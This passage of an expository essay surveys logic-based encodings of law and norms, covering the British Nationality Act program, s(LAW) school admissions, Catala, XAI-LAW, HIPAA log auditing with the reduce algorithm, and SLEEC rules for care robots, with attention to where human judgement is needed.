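2. Negation as failure turns this into the statement that the infant was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. That statement counts as showing the contrary, so the program does not find the infant to be a citizen.

The Act requires the opposite. The infant is a citizen because nobody can show that the unknown parents failed to qualify. The mistake comes from using "not" to mean both a failure to prove that a parent qualified and a proof that neither did.

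Sergot and colleagues fixed the rule by making the program identify both parents before it considers whether the contrary has been shown. The program then asks the user whether each parent lacked citizenship and settlement. They would have preferred to derive this from the Act, but there were too many ways of being or not being a citizen for that to be practical. The error was easy to notice because it defeated the obvious purpose of the section, but a subtler one would have remained in the program as an unnoticed default.

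The exercise also showed that the Act has no provision for cases where the parents turn up later and neither of them qualified, which removes the ground for the child's citizenship. A program would give a different answer the next time someone asked, but Parliament or a court would have to decide whether a child can lose citizenship that way.

By 1989 Kowalski had described the problem more generally. A rule in a logic program gives conditions under which something is true, and negation as failure adds that there are no others, whether or not the drafters meant that. Prolog treats every definition as complete in this way by default. Kowalski proposed restricting negation as failure to terms whose definitions somebody has explicitly declared complete. The Act makes such a declaration in section 37(4), which provides that nobody can be a Commonwealth citizen or British subject except under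 the Act.

Kowalski also shows how the way a legal restriction is encoded can hide a violation of it. Section 40(5) forbids the Secretary of State to deprive people of citizenship unless he is satisfied that it would not be conducive to the public good for them to remain citizens. If a programmer stores this as an ordinary "if" rule and then records that the minister has deprived someone of citizenship, the program infers that he must have been satisfied. Kowalski instead treats the provision as a constraint on the data, so deprivation without the required satisfaction produces an inconsistency that signals a violation.

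### Leith's objection

Later in 1986 the legal scholar Philip Leith attacked this kind of work in *The Computer Journal*. He argued that legal rules have no meaning apart from interpretation, and that what a statute requires becomes clear only when officials and judges apply it in a particular setting and for some purpose. If he is right, Sadri was interpreting the Act, with no authority to do so, rather than copying out rules that were already there, and the program presents her interpretation as the law.

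Some details of the program support him. Section 1(2) treats a foundling as meeting the conditions of section 1(1), which implies citizenship from birth. Because the date of birth may be unknown, the program dates citizenship from the day the child was found, a sensible approximation that Parliament did not make. The Act also refers to what someone's status would have been "but for" a death, and Sadri had to work out what the drafters meant and write extra rules to match.

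Sergot and colleagues had already limited their claims in a way that answers part of the objection. They set out to apply rules mechanically to individual cases and expressly did not try to simulate legal reasoning. They accepted that no rigorous method can prove that a formalisation matches its statute, and they compared their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory, which people also reach by trial and error. As a safeguard, they kept the program close to the wording of the Act so that the two were easier to compare. They reported that they found less imprecision than they expected and could usually see what the drafters intended without much trouble. This is weak evidence against Leith, because a team without a lawyer may not notice an ambiguity, and litigants had not yet had time to find one. In 1990 Kowalski and Sergot conceded more: they thought that a system with a single fixed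 interpretation could help with routine administration, but that disputes call for one that can hold several conflicting interpretations.

More recently, Heydari and Leowald (2026) replied in *Closing the Loop* that even if judges' moral and political views determine the rules, someone can formalise those rules afterwards. They take their account of how judges determine rules from the philosopher John Horty. Suppose a court rules that a moped is a "vehicle" because its motor and dangerous speed outweigh its recreational use. A later court must then classify a motor scooter with the same features as a vehicle, but it cannot classify a tricycle as one, because a tricycle has only the recreational feature. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so the court is free to decide either way, and its decision will bind later courts.

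Leith's claim about where legal rules come from still looks strong. Westermann and Benyekhlef studied bedbug disputes and found that judges asked whether the landlord had responded quickly and whether the tenant had cooperated, though neither question appears in the legislation. The 1986 program records the section of the statute but not who interpreted it. Leith's argument gives designers a reason to record who interpreted each section and on what authority, but it does not show that encoding a statute is pointless.

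### Two models from one query

Answer set programming can represent several interpretations of a statute, because one set of rules can have several stable models, each a self-consistent set of conclusions. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) use it in s(LAW), which encodes the criteria for admission to publicly funded secondary schools in the region of Madrid. s(LAW) runs on s(CASP), a goal-directed engine that starts from a query and returns only the part of a model that the answer depends on. Most other solvers for such programs first replace every variable with every possible value and then compute whole models.

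The central device is a pair of rules that refer to each other. Madrid gives priority to students who live or whose parents work in the school's district, and in a case of *force majeure*, such as a storm that closes a school, it can treat students from other districts as if they were nearby. The regulations do not list what counts as *force majeure*. The program therefore contains these two rules:

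```
force_majeure   :- not n_force_majeure.
n_force_majeure :- not force_majeure.
```

The sign ":-" means "if". If there is *force majeure*, the second rule does not apply, so "n_force_majeure" is absent and *force majeure* follows from the first rule. The opposite assumption follows from the second rule in the same way. Prolog would loop between the two rules, but s(CASP) detects the loop and returns a model for each assumption.

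Administrative discretion uses the same loop with conditions attached. Each school may add a criterion of its own. With shortened names, the pattern is:

```
applies(C)  :- criterion(C), purpose(C), not unlawful(C), not withheld(C).
withheld(C) :- not applies(C).
```

If the school's criterion is lawful and serves the purpose of the regulations, the program produces one model in which the criterion is applied and another in which it is not. If the criterion is unlawful, the program produces no model in which it is applied.

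Unknown facts need a third pattern, which separates a lack of evidence from evidence against. A statement such as "evidence(st01, large_family)" records that student 1 comes from a large family, and the same statement with a minus sign in front records proof that the student does not. If neither is on file, the program considers both possibilities. *Building Information Modeling Using Constraint Logic Programming* (Arias, Törmä and colleagues, 2022) applies this pattern to a building regulation under which windows must be wider than 0.60 metres, or between 0.50 and 0.60 metres if the room is small. The regulation does not define "small". The programmers count rooms under 10 square metres as small and rooms over 20 as not small, so for a room of 15 square metres the program produces two models, one in which the room is small and one in which it is not. A person has to decide whether a window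 0.55 metres wide is allowed there, because it passes in only one of the models. In their encoding, a window 0.70 metres wide passes in both and can be approved without a person's judgement.

Their hotel also has five rooms that nobody has measured, and these get the same two models as the 15-square-metre room. Measuring them would probably settle most of the five, but the 15-square-metre room needs someone with the authority to say what "small" means. A router that received only the pairs of models could not send each case to the right person, so it would also have to check whether the room's size is on file.

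### Six applicants

Arias and colleagues tested s(LAW) on six example students. All came from non-bilingual schools and were applying for the second year of a bilingual programme, which requires a B1 English certificate. An applicant needs one common ground, such as a large family, certain benefits or a disability in the family, and one specific ground, such as a sibling at the school or living nearby. An applicant who does not meet these conditions may still get in under the school's own criterion.

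| Student | Facts | May obtain a place? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large family, sibling at the school, B1 | Yes | None |
| 2 | Large family, sibling at the school, no B1 | No | None |
| 3 | Large family, B1, lives in another district, no sibling at the school | Yes | *Force majeure* |
| 4 | Sibling at the school, not a large family, benefit and B1 unknown | Yes | Receives the benefit and has B1 |
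| 5 | Foreign, and the school favours foreign students | Yes | The school applies its criterion |
| 6 | Belongs to an ethnic group that the school favours | No | None, because the criterion is unlawful |

For each answer, s(LAW) prints a justification in indented English. In student 3's justification, the school counts as near the family's home or work because of *force majeure*, and the next line shows that "it is assumed" to hold, so an official can see exactly which point needs a decision. The article's summary of results, however, lists "yes" for students 1, 3, 4 and 5, with a cautionary footnote for students 3 and 4 but not for student 5, whose place also depends on an assumption. A clerk who acted on that summary would admit three of the four students without anyone having checked the assumptions.

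The remedy is to ask the opposite question as well. If only one query succeeds, the answer is firm, but if the program finds one model in which student 4 gets a place and another in which the student does not, the case is unsettled. Arias and colleagues suggest collecting the models from both queries to find the missing information that would change the decision. A checker could use this as an escalation rule by running both queries for every applicant, deciding the cases where only one succeeds, and sending the others to a person with a list of the assumptions on which the outcome depends.

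That list should consist of questions, because there are soon too many complete models to compare. Student 4 has two unknowns and therefore four combinations, only one of which leads to a place. The goal-directed search helps by leaving out anything irrelevant to the query, but an official would still rather have ten questions than several hundred justifications.

### Who chooses in Madrid

Arias and colleagues report that most Spanish legal scholars do not accept a fully automated decision where an authority exercises discretion. They therefore designed s(LAW) to check the regulated part of a decision and offer the lawful options to the competent body. For the extra criterion, that body is the school. The published program does not identify who may declare *force majeure*.

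The two choices also differ in law, although the code produces both with the same loop. On their account of Spanish administrative law, a judge can review whether an authority applied a concept such as *force majeure* correctly, but not why a school preferred one lawful criterion to another. An official who receives two models would need to know whether to find the right answer or choose between acceptable ones, and the output does not show this.

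s(LAW) also does not properly record a choice. Once somebody has decided a point, a user can enter it as evidence, and later justifications will cite it. But an evidence statement holds only the student and the fact, so the decision-maker's name, the date and the reasons have to be recorded elsewhere. The problem is worse for *force majeure*, because it is a single statement about the whole region and each query can assume it afresh. If officials looked at two applicants from the same district separately, nothing would prevent them from accepting a model with *force majeure* for one and a model without it for the other.

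The programmers classified some admissions policies themselves. In their code, favouring foreign students promotes diversity, and favouring an ethnic group does too but is unlawful because it discriminates by race. Both classifications are plausible, but a court might have to rule on the first. This is a small case of over-claiming, because the code treats both as facts and the program never produces an alternative model in which either is wrong.

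There is little evidence that s(LAW) would work in a school office. The encoded rules are real, but six examples can show only that the patterns behave as intended. The article's abstract mentions benchmarks, but the article reports no run times and no trial with school staff. The regulations also rank applicants by points, the step that matters most when a school has too many of them, whereas s(LAW) only determines whether each applicant may obtain a place. Arias and colleagues leave the points tables for future work.

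### Recording the conflict

Other designs, such as Catala, a programming language for statutes, return a single result that includes the disagreement. As Heydari and Leowald explain, a Catala rule has a general case and a list of exceptions. If exactly one exception gives a value, the program returns it. If two or more do, it returns a conflict error, which points to an ambiguity in the statute. If nothing applies, it returns an empty error, which points to a gap. After either error, a person has to reread the law. Writing the French family benefit rules in Catala exposed a bug in the official software that calculates those benefits.

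An error halts the calculation. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues published a four-valued format for technical standards that lets the calculation continue, because the format records support for and against each fact separately. Every rule has its own identifier.

Suppose a standard for driver assistance requires a car with automatic braking to warn the driver before it brakes. The design documents show a warning, but in a simulation the car brakes without one. The rule applies, and there is evidence both that it was fulfilled and that it was violated. Under the reference policy, the report gives two verdicts, "noncompliant" and "conflicted". It also contains two kinds of diagnostic record, one identifying the fact with contradictory evidence and the other the rule affected by the contradiction. An engineer can use these records to trace the contradiction back to the simulation. If there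 were no evidence about the warning, the verdict would be "undetermined".

Rules can also refer to one another by identifier. One rule may exempt a product from another, or may apply only if the other has been violated, for example to require the manufacturer to notify a regulator. Complying with this additional requirement does not erase the original violation. The identifiers supply provenance within the rulebook, but the format's formal definition does not link them to a clause or edition of the standard, so the organisation must maintain that link itself.

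Fixed evidence produces one result, so no one chooses between models here. People instead choose the reporting policy, which an organisation can replace. In one proof, Yang and colleagues use a policy that returns "compliant" whenever it finds no violation. This is harmless in a proof about computational difficulty, but in a certification office it would pass every unsettled obligation, reintroducing at the reporting step the silent default that the format was built to avoid. Whoever selects the policy therefore needs as much authority as whoever settles individual cases. The paper is purely theoretical and has no case study showing how engineers would use the reports.

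### Snatched handbags and Italian judges

*XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) also lists alternatives, here for criminal courts. Its tool encodes articles of the Italian Criminal Code, including those on theft and robbery. Snatching an object is a form of theft, but it becomes robbery if the violence reaches the person. The difference depends partly on how closely the object adhered to the victim's body, for which the Criminal Code gives no measure. The program represents this closeness as a range of numbered levels and produces one model for each, so a judge can see which levels would lead to which offence.

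The user then adds evidence as constraints that remove models. For a photograph showing a gap between the victim's handbag and her waist, the published constraint excludes levels below 2. Elsewhere in the paper, level 4 stands for a tight hold, so the constraint appears to rule out the loose readings, although the photograph shows a loose bag. If this is a slip, it would make a finding of robbery more likely. A readable justification should help a judge catch this sort of mistake.

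The program uses a separate marker for conflicting precedents. In 2008 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, classified neck pain as an illness, which can make an assault a case of personal injury. In 2022 a court in Bari held that it was only pain. The usual maxims conflict here, because one gives priority to the later ruling and another to the higher court's, so the program reports a contradiction for a person to resolve.

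The tool also learns rules from past judgments, such as a rule that someone who slaps another person causes damage. Earlier judgments can guide Italian courts but do not become part of the code, so the program marks any conclusion that relies on a learned rule. A judge can then tell a conclusion based on the code from one based on earlier judgments. This distinction, which neither s(LAW) nor the British program makes, partly answers Leith's objection.

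Dovier and colleagues criticise s(LAW)'s goal-directed engine because it may return an answer even when the rules as a whole contradict one another and have no stable model. This can happen because the engine examines only what the query needs. For school admissions this may be an advantage, since an error in an unrelated article should not block every application, but somebody should still test the whole rulebook for consistency whenever it changes. Each group also claims that the other's approach scales badly, but neither paper reports a direct comparison. On 30 test cases, XAI-LAW took an average of 0.078 seconds to produce a written explanation and 1.65 seconds to draw one as a graph. Rule learning took between 0.2 seconds and nine minutes, depending mainly on how many candidate rules the system had to search.

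Dovier and colleagues intend the tool to support judges and advise against letting it decide alone. They suggest that a judge can reasonably accept a conclusion that holds in every model and should look harder at one that holds in only a few. The paper does not describe any record of which model the judge accepted. In one example, a real robbery, the attacker held the victim's head still and took her earrings. The programmers themselves set the adherence at level 4, reasoning that earrings are fastened to the earlobe. The program stores that number in the same form as the fact that the earrings were hers.

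## Auditing hospital disclosures under the HIPAA privacy rule

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) describes an audit method for American hospitals that separates judgements from recorded facts. Before any case arises, the method sorts the terms of each rule into those a program can settle and those that need a person. Its algorithm, reduce, takes a rule and a log of what the hospital did, checks everything the log can settle, and returns the rest as a new rule, the residual. The residual is in the same language as the original rule, so the hospital can run reduce on it again once the log has grown.

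The rules come from the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The Privacy Rule limits how American hospitals, doctors and insurers may use and share patients' information. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, had already translated its 84 clauses on sending information into logic. These clauses are templates in which each hospital has to replace abstract roles such as "covered entity" with its own doctors, nurses and departments.

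Access controls cannot enforce all of the privacy rule in advance. *Privacy through Accountability* (Datta, 2014) explains that some of the threat comes from staff who are authorized to open a record but then misuse it. Whether a disclosure is proper may also depend on its purpose, which the computer cannot observe, or on a later step not yet taken. Commercial audit tools of the time could flag suspicious entries, but auditors had to work out which ones broke the law.

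### Objective and subjective predicates

A predicate is a property or relation with slots to fill, such as send(p1, p2, m), which means p1 sends message m to p2. When the slots are filled, it becomes an atom, a single statement that is true or false. Garg and colleagues call a predicate objective if a program can decide it from logs or by calculation, and subjective if it needs human input.

Their main example is a simplified disclosure policy. A hospital may send a patient's health information to someone else only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. In slightly simplified notation:

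```
At every time, for all p1, p2, m, u, q, t:
  if    send(p1, p2, m) and purp(m, u)
        and tagged(m, q, t) and attr_in(t, phi)
  then  (inrole(p2, doctor of q) and purp_in(u, treatment))
        or q has consented to p1 sending t to p2
```

The "if" part covers each message m that has the purpose label u and is tagged as carrying information of type t about patient q, where t is a form of protected health information ("phi"). Everything here is objective except purp_in, which is true if the labelled purpose is a kind of treatment.

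Whether a predicate is objective or subjective depends on how the hospital keeps its records. "Tagged" is objective because the sender attaches the tag in a machine-readable format. A second example policy uses a predicate for what a message actually contains, which is subjective because a person has to read the text. Other subjective predicates concern beliefs. HIPAA lets a hospital send a patient's information to the police if it believes the patient's death was suspicious. The auditor then has to find out what the hospital believed at the time, and the best source may be the employee whose disclosure is under review.

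### Restricted quantifiers and mode checking

A hospital's log is seldom complete, so checking its entries cannot settle every rule. The policy also covers all possible messages, and there are infinitely many because a message can contain any text. The possible times are infinite too, so a program that tried every message and time would never finish.

However, only finitely many messages have actually left the hospital, and the policy matters only for those. Garg and colleagues therefore require every "for all" to include a restriction, a condition that selects the relevant cases, so "for all m, φ" becomes "for all m that satisfy c, φ". The restriction c may contain only objective predicates, because the program has to compute the list of cases itself.

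A restriction can still fail to produce a finite list. Mode checking, a technique from logic programming, catches this before the audit starts. For each objective predicate, the designer declares which slots must already have values (the inputs) and which slots the program can then fill (the outputs). A log query can fill every slot of "send", so it needs no input. "Tagged" needs a message as input and then yields the patients and types of information in its tags. The check reads the restriction from left to right and tracks which variables have values:

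- "send(p1, p2, m) and tagged(m, q, t)" passes, because "send" supplies the message that "tagged" needs.
- "send(p1, p2, m) and tagged(m2, q, t)" fails, because nothing supplies m2 and the program would have to inspect every possible message.

This check takes time proportional to the length of the rule. If a rule passes, every residual that `reduce` makes from it also passes, so the hospital can feed residuals back into `reduce`.

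In 2010, Basin, Klaedtke and Müller published a rival monitor for privacy and security rules that uses a stricter test than mode checking. According to Garg and colleagues, it requires each variable to appear in some predicate that holds for only finitely many things. The purpose label u makes the disclosure policy fail this test, because infinitely many possible messages could carry labels. The policy passes mode checking because the program looks up the label only after it has the message.

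Of the 84 HIPAA clauses, 81 fit the restricted language. The other three use a subjective predicate to select the cases, so Garg and colleagues treat the whole quantified passage as one subjective predicate. This keeps the algorithm sound, but a person must then both find the relevant cases and judge them.

### Logs that grow

The formal model of a log is a partial structure, L, which labels every atom true, false or unknown. Subjective atoms start as unknown. Objective atoms can be unknown because they concern the future, because another site holds the records, or because an event was not logged. Earlier monitors generally assumed a complete record of the past.

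A later log L′ extends L if it keeps every "true" and "false" in L. It may also change some unknowns to "true" or "false". New events, records from another site and an auditor's answers can extend a log.

Correcting an old entry does not extend the log. Suppose the staff register listed Dr Bell as a patient's doctor, and the hospital later finds that this was a mistake. The correction changes a "true" to "false", so the guarantees below no longer apply. Checking the residual again will not catch the error, because reduce has already removed the point about Dr Bell from it. A hospital that works from residuals therefore also needs to keep the original rule and rerun it whenever someone corrects an old entry.

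### The algorithm

One run takes a log L and a rule φ and returns a residual φ′, written reduce(L, φ) = φ′. It works through the rule piece by piece:

1. It replaces an atom with "true" or "false" if the log settles it, and otherwise leaves the atom as it is.
2. For "A and B" or "A or B", it reduces A and B separately and joins the results with the same word.
3. For "for all x that satisfy c, φ", it finds the cases t1 to tn that satisfy c in the log, reduces φ for each one, and joins the results with "and". It then adds a copy of the original rule that excludes t1 to tn.
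4. For "there is an x that satisfies c, for which φ", it does the same with "or".

The extra copy in steps 3 and 4 covers cases that the present log doesn't show. Without it, the residual would ignore tomorrow's messages.

Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates, that its output is correct, and that the residual φ′ is minimal. Correctness means that any extension of L satisfies φ exactly when it satisfies φ′, and violates φ exactly when it violates φ′. Minimality means that φ′ contains only atoms from φ that L leaves unknown. This requires the algorithm to resolve the atoms that L decides, whereas a program that returned φ unchanged would still terminate and be correct.

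Although minimal, the raw output may contain open atoms that can no longer affect the result, such as P in "true or P". A separate step simplifies such formulas according to the three-valued tables. Garg and colleagues prove that if the log settles every objective atom, the simplified residual is "true", "false", or a combination of subjective atoms joined by "and" and "or". An auditor can read that much more easily than a formula full of quantifiers.

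### The disclosure policy on four log entries

Suppose a hospital audits this log on day 10:

| Day | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 | Carol consents to the hospital sending her medication list to her insurer |
| 3 | The hospital sends M1 to the insurer, tagged "Carol, medications", purpose "billing" |
| 5 | The hospital sends M2 to Dr Bell, tagged "Dan, medications", purpose "test" |
| 7 | The hospital sends M3 to Dr Bell, tagged "Eve, medical history", purpose "surgery" |

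The staff register lists Bell as Dan's doctor but not as Eve's or Carol's. Assume for now that the log contains every consent given so far. Three messages satisfy the restriction, so reduce checks the "then" part of the policy three times:

| Message | Recipient is the patient's doctor | Purpose is treatment | Patient consented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | false | unknown | true | true |
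| M2 | true | unknown | false | purp_in(test, treatment) |
| M3 | false | unknown | false | false |

The program can't determine whether billing or even surgery is a kind of treatment, because purp_in is subjective. The results for M1 and M3 are the same either way, so nobody has to answer those questions. The result for M2 does depend on the answer, so the auditor receives one question, whether "test" is a kind of treatment. This question is about the label in general rather than Dan's message, so if the hospital stores the answer, it can reuse it for later messages with the same label.

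The policy covers all messages, so its overall result is "true and purp_in(test, treatment) and false", which simplifies to "false". This is logically correct, because the message about Eve broke the policy whatever "test" means. But the simplification also removes the question about Dan, so an auditor who received only the simplified formula would never see it. An implementation should simplify the result for each message separately.

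The verdict on M3 also depends on the assumption that the log records every consent. The full result from reduce is "false, or Eve consented at some other time up to day 7 that the log does not show". The program may delete the second half only if the log is complete. Garg and colleagues warn that deleting it when the log is incomplete could falsely report a violation. If the hospital keeps some consent forms on paper, the records office has to check them for Eve's consent. Negation as failure would assume completeness implicitly, whereas with reduce someone has to make that assumption explicitly.

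### A request with a deadline

The second example policy shows why an audit may need several runs. If a patient asks for her own information, someone in the records department must reply as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The log has entries for days 1, 3 and 7, and Alice requests her medical record on day 3. The first run returns an obligation to answer her by day 33, along with the original policy for any other requests.

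On day 11 Bob, who works in records, sends Alice a message. The second run starts from the residual and leaves the auditor three questions: whether the message contains Alice's medical record, whether it was infeasible to reply on day 3, and whether it was infeasible on day 7. The residual also allows for another reply before day 33, in case Bob's message doesn't meet the requirement.

The formula produces two questions about feasibility because the log contains two times before the reply. A busy hospital might record thousands of events between a request and its answer, and the formula would then produce a question for each one. The minimality theorem doesn't prevent this, since each of those atoms is open. An auditor would much rather have a single question about when the department could first have replied, so somebody has to translate the residual into that question first.

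Some rules can be checked without a human auditor. If a rule has no subjective predicates and refers only to the past, and the log is complete up to the present, the reduce algorithm finds any violation the first time it runs after the violation occurs. A hospital could then monitor compliance live by running reduce at every event.

### How much of HIPAA a program can settle

The formalised clauses contain 881 atoms, of which 578 are subjective. Garg and colleagues estimate that "a slight amount of design effort", such as standard message formats, would let a program check 402 of those 578. That would leave 176 for people, or 20 per cent of all atoms. Counted by clause, their estimates come out as follows:

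| Share of a clause's atoms that a program could settle after the redesign | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80 per cent, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50 per cent, but under 80 | 29 |
| Some, but under 50 per cent | 8 |
| None | 6 |

The paper's introduction gives the figures of 17 and 24 without mentioning the redesign, but its clause-by-clause table shows that they depend heavily on it. Without the redesign, only one clause has no subjective atoms, and no other clause gets above 75 per cent. Almost half of the 402 atoms are in five clauses. Three of these, with 37 or 38 subjective atoms each, are among the 17 that become fully automatic.

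The redesign may also leave the judgement to whoever fills in the form. A box for "the patient's authorisation is valid" would make that point machine-readable, but the person ticking it would still have to decide whether the authorisation is valid, probably in a hurry and before any auditor is involved.

These percentages count atoms in the text of the rule, not disclosures a program could clear, and an atom about someone's job title counts as much as one about a suspicious death. Suppose a clause joins five atoms with "and", and a program can settle four of them. The clause counts as 80 per cent automatic, yet a person must still review every disclosure that passes those four tests. The percentage can also understate how many disclosures the program can decide, because a disclosure that fails any of the four needs no human judgement. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a better estimate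 would require real hospital data on how often each clause applies.

Their more modest claim, that reduce helps even where most atoms are subjective, holds up better. The algorithm still finds the messages, people and dates each clause applies to, a job that could overwhelm an auditor working by hand.

### Implementation and encrypted logs

In October 2011 the same three researchers published a working version in *Policy auditing over incomplete logs*. They added limits on the time and memory that `reduce` needs, and sped it up by using each policy's structure to decide how to index the database. They tested it on simulated logs against the HIPAA Privacy Rule and concluded that it was fast enough for practical use. Simulated logs are a reasonable test of speed, but not of how many questions would reach an auditor in a real hospital. Garg's list of publications, *Research Papers*, links to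 the code and includes a 2014 paper on mode checking for monitors that work while a system is running.

A hospital may want to rent computing power for its audits without showing patients' data to the cloud company. Chowdhury, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases*, adapted the reduce algorithm for encrypted logs. The hospital encrypts every cell before uploading the log. The cloud company's computers can test whether two encrypted values are equal or which of two dates is earlier, and they return the result for the hospital to decrypt. The company learns which entries match, but not the names or dates.

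Checking deadlines required a new encryption method, because the program has to tell whether two encrypted dates are within 30 days of each other. Only seven of the 84 clauses contain such a time limit, but Chowdhury and colleagues mention a $1.3 million fine against Cignet Health, a Maryland provider, for violating one.

The audit of encrypted logs has two versions. The first added between 3 and 9 per cent to the running time, but the hospital must know before encrypting the log which columns the audit will compare. If a new policy compares different columns, the hospital has to encrypt the log again. The second version avoids this but added between 63 and 406 per cent to the running time. Both still return a residual for whatever a person must decide.

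### False labels

The audit of Dan's message took the label "test" as given. If a doctor looks up a patient out of curiosity and labels the transfer "treatment", the auditor has to decide only whether treatment is a kind of treatment, not whether the label is true. A message with no tag gets even less scrutiny, because it does not satisfy the restriction and so the policy never applies to it. Garg and colleagues note that tags may not match a message's content, but reduce cannot detect this.

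Related work tries to infer purposes from behaviour. Datta describes an account on which an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose. The algorithm in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) compares logged actions with how someone pursuing the purpose might act. It uses a Markov decision process, which models the possible situations, the available actions, their likely results and how well each result serves the purpose.

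If the log fits no behaviour that the model allows for someone pursuing the purpose named in the rule, the auditor can conclude that the employee was not pursuing that purpose. The employee has then broken a rule such as "use only for treatment", or obeyed one such as "never use for marketing". If some behaviour does fit, the algorithm is inconclusive, so it would not catch a doctor who, out of curiosity, opens the same records that a treating doctor would open. Before the first audit, somebody also has to model how a competent person pursues treatment, which takes a good deal of medical judgement.

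### After the disclosure

An audit can lead to a penalty and may deter other employees, but it happens after the information has been disclosed. Datta accepts this because the facts needed to prevent a violation are often missing at the time of the disclosure. If nobody answers a question, the algorithm keeps it in the residual rather than assuming an answer. Meanwhile, the disclosure stands, so the patient is in the same position as if the system had allowed it by default. The algorithm sets no deadline for an answer, though a hospital could add one.

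Garg and colleagues do not say who the auditor should be, and did not test whether auditors understand the questions or answer them consistently. As with s(LAW), the hospital has to record separately who answered and why. The formal model also cannot send different questions to different people, although questions about Alice's record department, Eve's consent forms and the meaning of "test" probably need to go to three different recipients. Auditors may also be unable to review every access. In an example from *Audit Mechanisms for Privacy Protection in Healthcare Environments*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, the budget covers inspections of only 30 out of 100 accesses.

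Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang (2021), in *Automating Audit with Policy Inference*, reduce that workload by reusing the auditor's decisions. Their algorithm infers a fragment of policy from log entries and submits it to the auditor. If the auditor approves the fragment, the algorithm applies it automatically to later entries of the same kind. This is much like storing the answer about "test", except that the auditor knowingly approves a rule. Mistakes also become more serious, because a fragment that is too broad will clear improper disclosures until someone reviews it.

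## Care robots whose rules come from named stakeholders

A care robot that finds someone on the floor has minutes to act, whereas a hospital auditor can take days because the disclosure under review has already happened. If two of the robot's rules conflict at that moment, somebody must have settled the conflict before deployment or be available to settle it while the robot runs. Researchers have proposed designs of both kinds. In both, the rules come from stakeholders, the people and institutions with an interest in how the robot behaves, such as patients, relatives, nurses, manufacturers and lawmakers.

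### Opening the curtains for an undressed resident

One way to settle conflicts in advance is to write SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced them in 2022 with the example of a nursing-home robot. Each rule has the form "when ... then ... unless ...":

- When a resident asks for open curtains, the robot opens them,
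- unless the resident is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and says why,
- unless the resident is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate such rules into logic, which requires an exact meaning for "unless". It is tempting to read "A unless B" as saying that exactly one of A and B is true. Their counterexample is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". If Ana is in Rome she may still join remotely, so the sentence says only that she attends if she is not in Rome. In a SLEEC rule, the words after "in which case" cover the other possibility. "A unless B, in which case C" therefore means "if not B then A, and if B then C". For the curtains, this gives three ordinary conditionals:

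1. If the resident asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
2. If the resident asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain.
3. If the resident asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

When the robot knows the facts and the resident has asked, exactly one of these applies. Troquard and colleagues also write the rule as a logic program with negation as failure, and the two versions part ways when a fact is missing:

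| Dressed? | Highly distressed? | Three conditionals | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any answer | Open | Open |
| No | Yes | Open | Open |
| No | No | Keep closed, explain | Keep closed, explain |
| Unknown | Yes | Open | Open |
| Unknown | No | No duty follows | Keep closed, explain |
| No | Unknown | No duty follows | Keep closed, explain |

The program treats a missing reading as "undressed" or "not highly distressed". A robot that cannot assess distress would leave an undressed resident behind closed curtains without indicating that it had assumed the distress level. With the conditionals, a checker could detect that no duty follows and have the robot ask the resident.

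Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete, so no fast method is known. This holds even if every condition and every duty is a single statement or its negation. The problem is easy if all conditions are negative and all duties are positive, but the curtain rule doesn't fit that restriction because "the resident asks" is a positive condition. Applying the rules to a single case is easier when all its facts are known, as it is in the four-valued format of Yang and colleagues. If the conditions refer only to sensor readings and the robot has all of them, it only has to work through the exceptions in order.

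### From a principle to a sensor reading

Townsend's method starts with a list of principles, such as privacy and autonomy, and a list of the robot's capabilities. Where a principle applies to a capability, the developers draft a rule, discuss it with experts and stakeholders, and add exceptions until nobody raises a new concern.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the intermediate steps between principle and rule for ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It fetches ingredients and gives reminders while the person cooks pasta, and calls for help after a fall or in a fire. The project chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. To turn autonomy into a rule, the stakeholders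 first chose assent as a proxy, a more concrete stand-in for the principle. The robot can ask for assent aloud and check for a spoken yes, which is much narrower than autonomy. The resulting rule forbids the robot to call emergency support for a fallen person who does not assent.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) replaces the two vague terms in the curtain rule with numbers. For "dressed", the resident sets a threshold, such as 0.8, and gives each kind of garment a value. A T-shirt at 0.4 and trousers at 0.5 add up to 0.9, so the resident counts as dressed. A nightgown alone reaches 0.8, while one sock and a hat total only 0.23. This is a sensible way to define a judgement term, because the person whose privacy is at stake decides what it means, but converting the term to numbers can also lead to over-claiming.

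The program determines whether a resident is "highly distressed" from age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate. A 40-year-old's heart rate counts as medium between 90 and 153 beats a minute and as high only above 180. These limits match common guidance for exercise, which sets a target range of 50 to 85 per cent of the maximum heart rate, estimated as 220 minus age. A 40-year-old resident sitting in a chair with a pulse of 130 would therefore have a medium reading. People can also be very distressed without unusual vital signs, and a nurse would probably notice distress that the sensors miss.

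### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

Rules that look reasonable separately can clash, particularly if lawyers, engineers and patients each contributed some. ALMI has a rule for smoke and another for falls:

- If the smoke detector goes off, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes.
- If someone is on the floor, it must call within four minutes. But if the person does not assent, it must not call for four minutes.

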